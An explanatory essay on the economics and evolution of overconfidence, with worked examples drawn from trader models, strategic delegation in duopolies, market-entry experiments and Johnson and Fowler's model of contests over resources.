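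There is one mix at which neither group changes, with 80 percent of Bobs honest and 40 percent of Anns checking. If honesty rises above 80 percent, fewer Anns check. Once fewer than 40 percent do, cheats begin to spread, which eventually makes checking worthwhile again. In simple models of selection between two groups, the shares of honest Bobs and checking Anns keep circling this mix without settling there. Perfect honesty can't last in such a model because it removes the reason to check.

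### How well do people recognize cooperators?

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested whether people can predict if strangers will cooperate. Small groups of strangers talked for up to half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma with one another in private and predicted what each partner would do. About 74 percent of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for random guesses. Predictions of defection were right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random guesses.

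This is clearly better than chance, but it may not be accurate enough for people with a conscience to do better than cheats. The figures imply that subjects expected cooperation from about 89 percent of those who cooperated and about 60 percent of those who defected. If Ann trusts Bob at these rates, he earns on average 0.89 × r if he is honest, where r is his reward for honesty, and 0.60 if he cheats. Honesty earns more only if r is above about 0.67, so cheats would still do better with the r of 0.6 used so far.

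Ann wouldn't gain much either. She would average 0.74 if she trusted everyone in such a population and about 0.75 if she used predictions of this quality, so the ability to make them is worth at most about 0.01 to her.

People may do even worse when the other side is trying to mislead them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They believed 61 percent of the true statements and 53 percent of the lies. If Ann trusted Bob at those rates, honesty would leave Bob better off only if r were above about 0.87.

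Most of these judges knew very little about the people they were judging, and the subjects who talked for half an hour had only just met. People who have known each other for years, or who can ask around, have more evidence than a face or a single conversation. They can look at how someone behaved when they could have gained by cheating, and a cheat can build a good record only by giving up those gains.

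## Why might overconfident traders beat rational ones?

The optimistic duopolist overestimated demand. A trader can similarly overestimate the accuracy of his own information, such as a tip or a forecast. Psychologists call this overprecision, and "overconfident" has that meaning in this section unless stated otherwise. Since the 1990s, theorists have found two different reasons why rational traders might not drive overconfident ones out of the market. A large overconfident trader may gain because his rivals know he is overconfident and trade less as a result. Even if nobody knows he is overconfident, a small trader may gain by taking risks that more cautious traders decline.

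### A duopoly in information

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, study a market with two informed traders and a group of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. A market maker sees only the total orders and sets a price at which he expects to break even. An informed trader with good news wants to buy, but the more he buys, the higher the price he pays, and the other informed trader's orders raise it further. The two are much like duopolists, whose output lowers the price for both. Kyle and Wang show that an overconfident trader may earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational himself.

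Later accounts differ on what the two traders in Kyle and Wang's model know. Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, describe them as acting on the same signal. Park (2022), in *Essays on Financial Markets with Asymmetric Information*, groups the model with those in which the errors in traders' signals are independent. The following calculation is a simplified reconstruction, not Kyle and Wang's own, and assumes a shared signal. If the signals differed, each trader would know less about what the other would order, and a rational trader would hold back less.

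Let m be the correct estimate, given the signal, of how far the asset's value lies above its usual level. A trader who gives the signal a weight of K believes the figure is Km, so K = 1 is rational, and K = 1.25 means that he overrates the news by a quarter. The market maker raises the price by λ for each unit of total orders. If the traders order x₁ and x₂, trader 1 expects a profit of

x₁ × (K₁m − λx₁ − λx₂).

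Noise orders average zero, so they drop out. Trader 1's best order is (K₁m − λx₂) / 2λ. Solving this together with the matching condition for trader 2 gives

λx₁ = (2K₁ − K₂)m / 3 and λx₂ = (2K₂ − K₁)m / 3.

Trader 2 therefore orders less when trader 1 is more confident.

We still need the market maker's λ. Let the two informed orders add up to Bm, and choose units so that m and the noise orders each have a standard deviation of 1. The market maker's best estimate of the asset's value then rises by λ = B / (B² + 1) for each unit of total orders. Adding the two equations above gives λB = (K₁ + K₂) / 3, which we can call S. Trader 1's true average profit works out to

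[(2K₁ − K₂) / 3] × √((1 − S) / S).

| Pair | Orders per unit of m | Price impact λ | Average profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rational traders | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.471 | 0.236 and 0.236 |
| Overconfident (K = 1.25) and rational | 1.15 and 0.58 | 0.433 | 0.289 and 0.144 |
| Two overconfident traders (K = 1.25) | 1.12 and 1.12 | 0.373 | 0.186 and 0.186 |

The overconfident trader earns 22 percent more against a rational rival than he would if he were rational. Some of this is the Stackelberg advantage from the duopoly. If the market maker had kept λ at 0.471, the game would have been the same as the duopoly in which a firm overestimates demand of 120 by 30, and the overconfident trader would have earned 0.265, or 12.5 percent more. The rest of the gain arises because the market maker moves the price less for an order of a given size, since such an order usually reflects smaller news when informed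 traders respond more strongly to news.

The market maker breaks even, so everything the informed traders earn comes from the noise traders. Their average loss falls from 0.471 when both informed traders are rational to 0.373 when both are overconfident. The noise traders benefit from the informed traders' rivalry, as the duopolists' customers did.

### Being overconfident and being thought overconfident

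In *Speculating against an overconfident market*, Caballé and Sákovics distinguish speculators' own confidence from the confidence they attribute to their competitors. We can separate the two in the reconstruction by letting trader 2 and the market maker be wrong about how confident trader 1 is. Trader 2 is rational throughout. The table gives trader 1's average profit.

| | Others think trader 1 is rational | Others think he is overconfident |
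|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 is rational | 0.236 | 0.325 |
| Trader 1 is overconfident (K = 1.25) | 0.203 | 0.289 |

A trader earns more when other traders believe he is overconfident, whether or not he is. Actually being overconfident reduces his earnings for any given set of beliefs they hold about him. He would therefore do best as a rational trader with a reputation for overconfidence, and the bias helps him only if he can't get that reputation without it.

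### Why a fund owner might want an overconfident manager

Suppose two investment funds compete in this market, and each owner can hire either a rational manager or an overconfident one with K = 1.25. The owners have accurate beliefs and care only about profit. If the other fund has a rational manager, an owner earns 0.289 by hiring an overconfident manager and 0.236 by hiring a rational one. If the other fund has an overconfident manager, the figures are 0.186 and 0.144. Both owners therefore hire overconfident managers, and each earns 0.186 instead of the 0.236 they would each earn if both hired rational managers.

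Kyle and Wang found this prisoner's dilemma for only some parameter values. In the reconstruction, the dilemma disappears if the only overconfident managers available are too overconfident. With K = 1.48, such a manager earns 0.299 against a rational one, but two of them would earn only 0.057 each. An owner whose competitor has hired one does better with a rational manager, who earns 0.079, so one fund hires an overconfident manager and the other hires a rational one. If owners can choose managers with any degree of confidence, both choose K = 21/16, or about 1.31, and earn 0.165 each.

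Delegation also works only if it can't be undone, like the bet in Schelling's house sale. The owner would have a reason to override the manager, because once a rational rival has settled on 0.58 units for each unit of m, the owner would prefer an order of 0.87 to the manager's 1.15.

Selection could also favor overconfident traders without any owner choosing them. Given the same profits, traders with K = 1.25 earn more than rational traders whichever type they meet, so under payoff-monotonic selection they would take over a population that meets in random pairs. Wang, Kyle's co-author, later built a dynamic version of the model, and Hirshleifer and Luo report that overconfident traders can survive in the long run in that version too.

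In *Aggressiveness and Survival of Overconfident Traders* (1998), Benos reached a similar conclusion for traders whose signals are only partly correlated. Hirshleifer and Luo quote his explanation: "Our result comes from a first mover advantage, not from excessive risk-taking." They also cite a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which some traders overreact to news because they neglect base rates (how common each outcome was to begin with). This also gives them a first-mover advantage, so a trader who reliably overreacts can benefit even without a high opinion of himself.

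Overconfidence can also reduce trading. Park compares traders who overestimate their own information with traders who underestimate everyone else's. When the errors in their signals are correlated, for example because they all read the same news, the first kind of overconfidence increases trading and the second reduces it. A fund that hired a manager only because he underestimated his competitors' information might therefore get less trading than it would from a rational manager.

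### Boldness that nobody has to notice

In all of these models, the traders are large enough to move the price. Hirshleifer and Luo consider a market in which every trader is too small to do so and takes the price as given. No one holds back for fear of an overconfident rival, so commitment has no value. Rational and overconfident traders are equally risk-averse and receive the same signal about an asset, but overconfident ones underestimate the variance of the signal's error. Noise traders buy and sell at random.

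A simple example shows how the overconfident traders can earn more. Suppose the asset's value has a mean of 100 and a variance of 1. Traders see a signal equal to the true value plus an error. The error has a variance of 1, but overconfident traders believe its variance is only 0.5. After seeing the signal, a rational trader estimates the remaining variance of the asset's value at 1/2, while an overconfident one estimates it at 1/3. With a risk aversion of 1, each trader buys an amount equal to his expected profit per unit divided by his estimate of the remaining variance.

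Suppose the signal is 100, so there is no news, but noise traders have sold enough to push the price down to 99. Everyone who sees the signal expects the asset to be worth 100. The rational trader buys 1 / (1/2) = 2 units and the overconfident one buys 1 / (1/3) = 3. They make average profits of 2 and 3.

Now suppose there is no noise trading and the signal is 103. The rational trader correctly raises his estimate to 101.5, while the overconfident one raises his to 102. If there are equal numbers of each, the price settles at 101.8. Each overconfident trader buys 0.6 units from a rational one, paying 0.3 per unit more than they are worth, and so loses 0.18 on average.

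Overconfident traders gain when noise moves the price and lose when their own trades push it too far. While they are rare, they lose nothing from their own effect on the price. The price is then 101.5, and an overconfident trader who buys 1.5 units pays what the units are worth on average. A few overconfident traders can therefore invade a rational market whenever there is some noise trading. As they become more common, their trades move the price against them and their advantage shrinks.

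Hirshleifer and Luo prove that the market converges to the same mix from any starting point at which both types are present. The long-run share of overconfident traders is

a²σx²σc²σθ² / (σε² − σc²),

or 100 percent if the formula gives more than 1. Here a is risk aversion, σx² is the variance of noise trading, σθ² is the variance of the asset's value, σε² is the true variance of the signal's error, and σc² is the variance that overconfident traders believe it has. The share is higher if noise traders are more erratic, if the asset's value varies more, or if everyone is more risk-averse. With a, σθ² and σε² all equal to 1, and σx² equal to 0.5, we get:

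| Error variance that overconfident traders perceive (the truth is 1) | Long-run share of overconfident traders |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

Mildly overconfident traders drive out the rational ones, while severely overconfident traders survive only as a minority. They disappear if they think their signal is perfect or if there is no noise trading.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann had already shown that traders who underestimate risk can do well by holding more of a risky asset that pays a premium. Hirshleifer and Luo rule out this effect by assuming the asset is in zero net supply, so any amount one trader holds is owed by another. Their overconfident traders profit equally from buying and selling short.

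The paper attributes the profits mainly to the overconfident traders' strong reaction to the signal, and remarks that the effect would persist even if those traders didn't underestimate risk. Its equations don't support this. In the example, the strong reaction to a signal of 103 earned nothing when overconfident traders were rare and lost money when they were common. The profit came from buying 3 units at 99 instead of 2, which these traders did because the signal made them too sure that the asset was worth about 100.

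### Profit and utility

An overconfident trader in this market earns more money, but he isn't better off by his own standards. With a risk aversion of 1, a trade is worth its average profit minus half the variance of that profit. The rational trader who buys 2 units at 99 has an average profit of 2 and a true variance of 2, so the trade is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to him. The overconfident trader has an average profit of 3 and a true variance of 4.5, so his trade is worth only 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. Selection based on utility would favour the rational trader here. Hirshleifer and Luo base selection on profit instead, because people who imitate a successful trader can see his profit more easily than the risk he took.

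In this market, as in the earlier example of the two investors, overconfidence beats caution but doesn't beat maximizing expected profit. A trader with correct beliefs and a risk aversion of 2/3 instead of 1 would buy 3 units at 99, just as the overconfident trader does. When the signal was 103 and the price 101.8, he would sell 0.9 units and gain 0.27 on average, while the overconfident trader would lose 0.18. If traders differed in risk aversion as well as beliefs, selection on profit would favour less risk-averse traders with accurate beliefs over overconfident ones.

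Selection also probably would not follow average profit. Hirshleifer and Luo argue that in a very large population, the average result of each type equals its expected profit. This would be true if each trader's luck were independent, but in their market, all traders of one type see the same signal and hold the same position in the same asset, so they gain or lose together. Their luck averages out only over many periods, and by then some may have gone broke. Traders who reinvest everything can also lose money on a strategy with a positive average return. If a strategy gains 60 percent in half of all years and loses 50 percent in the rest, its average return is 5 percent, but one good year and one bad year leave such a trader with 80 percent of what he started with.

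The advantage also depends on which mistake traders make. *On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment* (Luo, 2018) studies traders in competitive markets who fixate on a company's earnings and underestimate both the average payoff of the asset and its variance. They make less money than rational traders and die out in the long run. Luo concludes that underestimating risk doesn't help them exploit the mispricing that noise traders cause in this setting, although it had been the popular explanation of how irrational traders do so.

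Rational traders can also adjust by choosing not to buy information. García, Sangiorgi and Urošević (2004), in *Overconfidence and market efficiency with heterogeneous agents*, point out that the models of Kyle and Wang and of Benos rule this out by taking it as given who is informed. In their own model, which has many small traders, each decides whether to pay for a signal. Overconfident traders are the most willing to pay, and by trading aggressively on what they learn, they reveal more of it through the price. Some rational traders then stop paying for the signal and rely on the price instead.

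In their model, a trader who thinks his signal is twice as accurate as it is adds as much information to the price as two rational traders with signals. Suppose 50 of 100 traders would buy the signal if all were rational. If 10 of the 100 are overconfident to this degree, they add as much information as 20 rational traders, and only 30 rational traders buy the signal. The price is then exactly as informative as it would be if all were rational, although only 40 traders are informed. As long as some rational traders still buy the signal, overconfidence changes neither prices nor the profits of rational traders. In Kyle and Wang's market, by contrast, the rational trader loses a good part of his profit to an overconfident rival.

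### A laboratory market

In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen (a different Wang and a different Friedman from those above) measured how overconfident 112 people were and then how much they earned by trading. Most were students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In each session, eight people traded an asset online for 14 rounds. Everyone started each round with two units and could borrow freely to buy more. At the end of the round, each unit paid either 300 or 100 points, with equal chances.

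Each subject first saw two balls drawn from a hidden bag. Most of the balls in the bag were black if the asset was going to pay 300, and most were white if it was going to pay 100. The majority colour made up 60 percent of the balls in a low-precision bag and 80 percent in a high-precision one. Someone who saw two black balls from a low-precision bag should have put the chance of a high payout at 69 percent and valued the asset at 238. Wang and colleagues counted a subject who said 258 as overconfident by 20 points. Subjects then traded for three minutes, posting offers or accepting other people's.

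Wang and colleagues compared four information settings. In two, all subjects had signals of the same precision, either low or high, and knew this. In the third, half the subjects had high-precision signals and half had low-precision ones, and everyone knew that too. The fourth was the same as the third, except that subjects knew the precision of their own signal but not anyone else's. They consider this last setting the most realistic. They invited subjects who had done better than average back for sessions with experienced traders.

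Overconfidence had no clear effect on the profits of overconfident newcomers. Among experienced traders in the most realistic setting, profit was about 4.3 points lower for each extra point of overconfidence. The estimates imply a profit of 528 points for a trader at the border of overconfidence and about 442 for one who was overconfident by 20 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in two other settings, the one with a known mix of signals and the one with only low-precision signals. But the coefficients behind this conclusion measure the difference from the most realistic setting. Adding the two together gives the effect within each setting:

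| Setting (experienced, overconfident traders) | Difference from the most realistic setting | Change in profit per point of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision, others' precision unknown | – | −4.3 |
| Mixed precision, known to all | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| All low precision | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| All high precision | +1.9 (not significant) | −2.4 |

Overconfidence went with higher profits only when traders knew that the signals were mixed. Even then, the gain was small, about 13 points for a trader who was overconfident by 20 points. Judging by the standard errors, it could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two mixed settings is larger and statistically significant, but each setting had only two sessions with experienced traders, so the difference may reflect a few unusual groups.

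The contrast, if real, may depend on how much traders trusted the market price. Prices generally moved too little in response to the traders' combined information. Among experienced traders, more overconfident groups had prices closer to the level that information justified when traders knew that signal quality was mixed, but further from it when they didn't know how good other people's signals were. Wang and colleagues suggest that holders of low-precision signals relied more on the price when they knew that half the market was better informed. The same explanation might apply to profits, since someone who overrates a poor signal and has no particular reason to think that others know more is likely to trade against better-informed people.

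Commitment had little chance to work in the experiment. Subjects saw bids, offers and past prices, but not how confident the other traders were, and each subject was only one of eight traders. The experiment also had no noise traders, who supply the profits in Hirshleifer and Luo's model, although subjects who misread their signals may have played a similar part. The eight traders' combined holdings paid the same total in a given round however they traded, so one person could gain from trading only at another's expense.

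Both theories also assume that overconfident people trade more, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Subjects who overrated their information did not generally show overplacement, which means expecting to rank higher in profit than they did. The correlation between the two was close to zero among newcomers and weak among experienced traders. Three minutes of trading did not noticeably reduce overplacement.

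## Does overconfidence pay for firms that compete on products or enter new markets?

A fund owner can gain by handing trades to an overconfident manager. Similarly, the owner of a factory or shop can hire a manager who will compete differently than he would, and let rivals know it. He might use an unusual pay contract or choose a manager with mistaken beliefs. "Overconfidence" here mostly means overestimating demand or one's ability to keep costs down. In the entry experiment below, it means overplacement, or ranking oneself too high relative to others.

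### Paying a manager to sell too much

Economists call the contract version strategic delegation. John Vickers published the idea in 1985, and two papers developed it in 1987. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study owners who care only about profit but pay their managers on a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers know each other's contracts when they choose how much to produce.

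Let the price be 170 minus total output and the unit cost 50, so that the margin is 120 − q₁ − q₂, as in the duopoly used so far. The unit cost reduces profit but not revenue, so a manager whose pay depends 52 percent on profit and 48 percent on revenue acts as if a unit cost 26. He produces as much as a manager paid only on profit who overestimates demand by 24, which is the overestimate that survives evolution in this market. Both owners choose contracts with this effect, so they end up in the same prisoner's dilemma as the optimists.

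Customers gain from these sales bonuses, as they do from optimism, and production shifts towards the firm with lower costs. If one firm's unit cost is 40 and the other's is 60, the lower-cost firm makes 71 percent of the output with the bonuses and 62.5 percent when pay depends only on profit.

Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become profit maximizers as the number of firms grows without limit. A monopolist also wants a profit maximizer, since it has no rival to influence. Extending the example to more firms shows what happens in between:

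| Number of firms | Extra value the manager puts on each unit | Profit per firm without bonuses | Profit per firm with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 24 | 1,600 | 1,152 |
| 3 | 24 | 900 | 432 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 119 | 14 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.01 |

The bonus fades as firms are added, but the margin fades faster, so bonuses destroy a growing share of a shrinking profit.

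### Hiring an optimist

An owner who can't or doesn't want to write such a contract can instead hire an optimist and pay him based on profit. *CEO confidence bias and strategic choice* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) describes papers by Florian Englmaier from 2010 and 2011, and one with Markus Reisinger from 2014, in which owners gain by hiring chief executives who overestimate how much actions such as research spending will help the firm.

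Overconfidence can help a firm in a research race by leading its rival to invest less. Suppose two firms each choose a probability x of making a discovery, at a cost of 100x². A firm that succeeds alone earns 100, but if both succeed, competition wipes out the profit. If both managers value the prize correctly, each chooses a probability of 1/3 and their firms earn 11.1 each on average, after costs. If one manager overestimates the prize by a quarter and the rival knows this, he chooses 45 percent and the rival chooses 27 percent. The optimist's firm then earns 12.4 on average and the rival 7.4. If both managers are this optimistic, their firms average only 8.9 each, though the chance that at least one makes the discovery is 62 percent, compared with 56 percent when both value the prize correctly.

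Schroeder and colleagues find that overconfidence also pays when a firm's research helps its competitor, for instance because a cheaper production method leaks out. An enthusiast encourages his rival to do more research, which benefits his own firm.

Schroeder and colleagues reach a different result when one firm sets its output and the other sets its price. Both owners then want "underconfident" executives, meaning ones who choose a lower output or a lower price than a maximizer would. Although both executives are called underconfident, the one who sets output competes less aggressively than a maximizer, and the one who sets price competes more aggressively.

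### What the manager is wrong about

When firms compete on quantity, a manager who overestimates demand or underestimates his costs produces more, so it hardly matters which error he makes. When they compete on price, overestimating demand leads him to charge more, while underestimating costs leads him to charge less. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, and each unit costs 10 to make. Firm 2's manager has accurate beliefs.

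| Firm 1's manager | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate beliefs | 25.0 | 25.0 | 225 | 225 |
| Overrates demand by 3 units | 26.8 | 25.7 | 231 | 247 |
| Underrates unit cost by 3 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 214 | 204 |

When firms compete on price, a manager who overestimates demand is worth hiring because he charges more and his rival raises prices in response. A manager who underestimates his costs is also overconfident in the ordinary sense, but he isn't worth hiring because he charges less and his rival cuts prices too.

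A sales bonus makes a manager act as if costs were lower, so owners of firms that compete on price should penalize sales instead. Fershtman and Judd show that they do, and that both firms end up with higher profits. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms behave more like perfect competitors when they compete on quantity and more like a cartel when they compete on price.

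A manager can overrate demand by overestimating either how many customers there are or how much they want the product. Only the second mistake can lead him to charge more than a realist would. If he believes there are twice as many customers as there really are but is right about their tastes, he sets the same price as a realist, because doubling the number of customers doubles both the gain and the loss from a price change.

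This may be why accounts of Englmaier and Reisinger's model are hard to reconcile. Pires and Santos-Pinto (2020), in *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry*, report that owners in that model hire optimists under both kinds of competition, which lowers prices and industry profit. Schroeder and colleagues report that in studies of product markets, managers' biases reduce welfare when firms compete on price, which suggests higher prices. They also list Englmaier and Reisinger's paper among models in which firms first invest in cutting their costs. A manager who expects to sell a lot expects to gain more from a lower unit cost, so he invests more. The saving could lower prices even though his optimism about demand pushes them up. If so, the model is consistent with the table above and adds cost-cutting as a second channel.

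### Misreading one's own sales data

A firm can profit from a mistake without hiring a biased manager. *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) models firms that set prices or advertising budgets with algorithms that may misestimate how customers respond. Each firm does what looks best given its estimates, and the biases are in equilibrium when no firm could earn more with a different bias.

An earlier version, *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020), has a worked example, which we reproduce here using the demand from the last table and no production costs. Suppose a shop charges 24 on quiet days and 26 on busy ones, while its rival always charges 25. Customers want 0.8 more units on busy days at any price, so the shop sells 15.6 units on quiet days and 14.4 on busy ones. An analyst who ignores the difference between the days estimates that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 0.6 units,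 when the true reduction is 1. Under that estimate, the shop's average price of 25 appears to maximize profit.

| | Accurate rival | Rival with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of an accurate shop | 278 | 352 |
| Profit of a shop that makes the error | 287 | 375 |

A shop earns more by making the error, whatever its rival does, and the equilibrium estimate is 0.6. If both shops make the error, both earn more than if neither did, at their customers' expense. The rival needs to see the shop's prices but doesn't need to see its algorithm.

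Better analysis could lower such a shop's profit. If one of the two erring shops ran a proper price experiment for a week, it would find that it earned 400 at a price of 20 instead of 375, but once both shops had adjusted to its new method, it would earn 352. Comparing his profit with his competitor's could also mislead an owner. If only one shop makes the error, it earns 287 while its accurate competitor earns 352. Its owner would probably drop the method after seeing that gap, although dropping it would lower his profit.

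Berman and Heller find that firms overestimate how well their advertisements work, and so spend too much on them. They also find that firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. Both findings agree with field evidence. Compared with firms that estimate correctly, these firms all earn more if their choices are strategic complements and less if they are strategic substitutes.

### Owners, evolution and secret contracts

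Delegation and evolution lead to the same outcome in the duopoly because each settles at an equilibrium of the same game over types. Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), however, argue in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* that the two lead to different outcomes. In their market, evolution produces sellers who value sales for their own sake and compete harder, while delegation changes nothing.

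The result depends on the contract. In the main model, the agent pays the production costs and receives a fixed amount for each unit he sells. He has no reason to care about the market price, so he doesn't respond to the rival. An owner who sets the amount per unit is in effect choosing a quantity. Neither owner can make the other's agent produce less, so the result is the ordinary Cournot outcome.

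Dufwenberg and Güth add that giving the agent a share of the revenue would make no difference, but this seems too strong. In their market, the price is 1 minus total sales, and producing x units costs x²/2 plus a fixed amount. Ordinary duopolists sell 0.25 each, and evolved sellers, who value each sale at an extra 1/11, sell 0.273. Suppose both agents keep all the revenue, receive an extra 1/11 per unit, and pay their owners a fixed fee, much as a franchisee does. They have the same incentives as the evolved sellers, so they also sell 0.273 each, and neither owner can gain by changing his contract. Delegation can therefore lead to either outcome.

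Fershtman and Judd had already considered this problem. If owners knew exactly what demand would be, they could order their managers to produce a fixed quantity, and both would prefer the Cournot outcome to competing through bonuses. They think bonuses are more plausible when demand is uncertain at the time of the contract, because an owner then wants a manager who adjusts to conditions, and such a manager will also give way to an aggressive rival. But if costs are uncertain and vary independently between the two firms, a bonus fixed in advance will often be the wrong size, so owners distort their managers' incentives less.

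All of this requires that rivals know the contract. Dufwenberg and Güth conclude that if each owner keeps his contract secret, the ordinary Cournot outcome returns, as it does when evolving dispositions are hidden. Publishing the contract isn't enough if the owner and his manager can secretly renegotiate it and split the extra profit once the rival has retreated.

An optimistic manager is harder to renegotiate with. Schroeder and colleagues point out that tying a manager's pay to profit may not change what he does if the problem is his beliefs, because he already thinks he is maximizing profit. The owner can still overrule or dismiss him, so the strength of the commitment depends on how independent he is.

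Bargaining can also undo delegation when owners and managers negotiate the contract instead of the owner dictating it. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini find that both firms may then return to plain profit maximization, which frees them from the prisoner's dilemma. Whether they do depends on how much bargaining there is and how similar the products are.

Laboratory evidence gives the theory little support. In an experiment published in 2004 by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, owners in a duopoly chose between a plain profit contract and one with a sales bonus. The theory predicted that owners would offer the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice made sense, because when the two managers had different contracts, they didn't produce the quantities the theory required. Committing to higher sales doesn't help a firm if its rival refuses to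 cut output, though people in a laboratory may resent a rival's advantage more than a real firm would.

### Too many entrants

Deciding whether to enter a market is a different problem from competing in one, because a newcomer that misjudges its ability can lose its whole stake. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people to make this mistake.

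Groups of a dozen or more students decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a set number of firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and students who stayed out neither gained nor lost. With room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group. Chance decided the ranks in some rounds. In others they depended on a test of skill or knowledge, and students didn't learn their ranks until the end.

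More people entered when ranks depended on skill than when they depended on chance. The same people faced the same prizes in both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling can't explain the difference. Subjects' forecasts of how many others would enter suggest that they expected many competitors and thought they would outperform them.

The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill at sports or trivia would help them earn money. As a group, these entrants usually made a profit when chance decided the ranks but lost money in most rounds when skill did. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect".

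Overconfidence had little chance to deter anyone in this experiment, because subjects chose simultaneously and couldn't tell who was overconfident. It can pay when rivals recognize it. Suppose a market has room for only one firm. A firm that enters alone earns 50, but if two enter, each loses 10. Two realistic firms that can't coordinate each enter with probability 5/6 and earn zero on average. An overconfident firm overrates its prospects so much that it enters even when it is certain its rival will too. If the rival knows this, it stays out and the overconfident firm earns 50. If the rival doesn't know, it still enters with probability 5/6, and the overconfident firm earns zero on average, the same as a realistic firm.

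Known overconfidence deters rivals while it is rare, but when two bold firms meet, each loses 10, even if they recognize each other as bold. If firms meet in random pairs, the bold type spreads until it makes up 5/6 of the population and its average profit has fallen to zero. The market is then about as overcrowded as before, with both firms entering in 71 percent of meetings, compared with 69 percent when every firm was a realist.

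### Who moves first

Pires and Santos-Pinto study two firms that will both enter a market, where each can commit to its output early or wait and see what the other does. Each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be zero or high, and only that firm receives information about it. The rational firm always knows its cost. When the overconfident firm's cost is high, the firm mistakes it for zero with probability s. The rational firm knows its rival is prone to this error, but the overconfident firm thinks the rational firm is wrong about that.

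In the paper's main equilibrium, a firm commits early if it believes its cost is low and waits if it believes its cost is high. If s is 0.2, the overconfident firm commits early 60 percent of the time and the rational firm 50 percent, so the overconfident firm is the sole leader in 30 percent of cases and the rational firm in 20 percent.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and the high cost is 20. The average results are as follows:

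| | Both firms rational | One firm overconfident (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of firm 1 (the overconfident one, if any) | 878 | 907 |
| Profit of firm 2 (always rational) | 878 | 808 |
| Consumers' gain from buying | 2,056 | 2,091 |

The overconfident firm in Pires and Santos-Pinto seems to come out ahead because its rival produces less. When the rival has a low cost and commits early, it expects more competition and produces 37 units instead of 40. This raises the overconfident firm's average profit by 44, while its own mistakes lower it by 15. Pires and Santos-Pinto instead attribute the gain to leading more often, minus the loss from producing too much. But leading by mistake reduces the firm's profit, since a firm that mistakes a high cost for a low one and commits early earns 439 on average, when it would have earned 585 by recognizing its cost and waiting.

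The gain disappears when mistakes become expensive. If the high cost is 40 instead of 20, the overconfident firm earns 791, compared with 796 if both firms were rational. If s is above roughly 0.65, the equilibrium breaks down, because a rational firm with a low cost would rather wait than commit early when its rival nearly always commits early. If both firms are overconfident, they are likely to commit early to large outputs, which benefits customers but hurts both firms.

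The model also has equilibria in which one firm always commits early and the other always waits, whatever their costs. In one of these, the rational firm always leads. Pires and Santos-Pinto set these equilibria aside without ruling them out, so a slight bias makes a firm more likely to lead only in equilibria where timing depends on what firms believe about their costs.

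## Why would overconfidence evolve in contests over resources?

When two animals want the same carcass or two states want the same province, each side chooses whether to claim it or leave it to the other, rather than adjusting outputs or prices in response to each other as firms in a market do. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) models such contests and finds that those who overestimate their own strength can do better than those who judge it correctly, even if nobody knows about the bias. In this section, "overconfidence" means overestimating one's own strength or performance, except in some of the experiments at the end, which measure overplacement.

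### Two bears and a carcass

In the model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither does, both get nothing.

Each individual is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength by an amount ε. It also adds a fixed amount k to its estimate of its own strength, where k is positive for an overconfident individual and zero for an unbiased one. It claims the prize whenever it believes it is stronger than its rival.

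Suppose two bears find a carcass worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a fight. One has a strength of 50 and the other 45, and each misjudges the other's strength by 10, either too high or too low. If both are unbiased, the stronger bear sees its rival's strength as either 55 or 35, so it claims the carcass half the time. The weaker bear sees either 60 or 40, so it also claims half the time. The stronger bear earns 37.5 on average.

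If the stronger bear overrates itself by 10, it believes its strength is 60 and always claims. It gets 100 when its rival stays away and 50 after a fight, so it averages 75. If the weaker bear is overconfident instead, it believes its strength is 55 but still claims only when it sees 40, so the bias makes no difference. But in a contest with a gap of 15, overconfidence leads the weaker bear into fights that an unbiased bear would avoid.

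The table gives a bear's average payoff when it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker one:

| | Gap of 5, unbiased rival | Gap of 5, overconfident rival | Gap of 15, unbiased rival | Gap of 15, overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident by 10 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Unbiased | 25 | 6.25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Overconfident by 10 | 43.75 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 |

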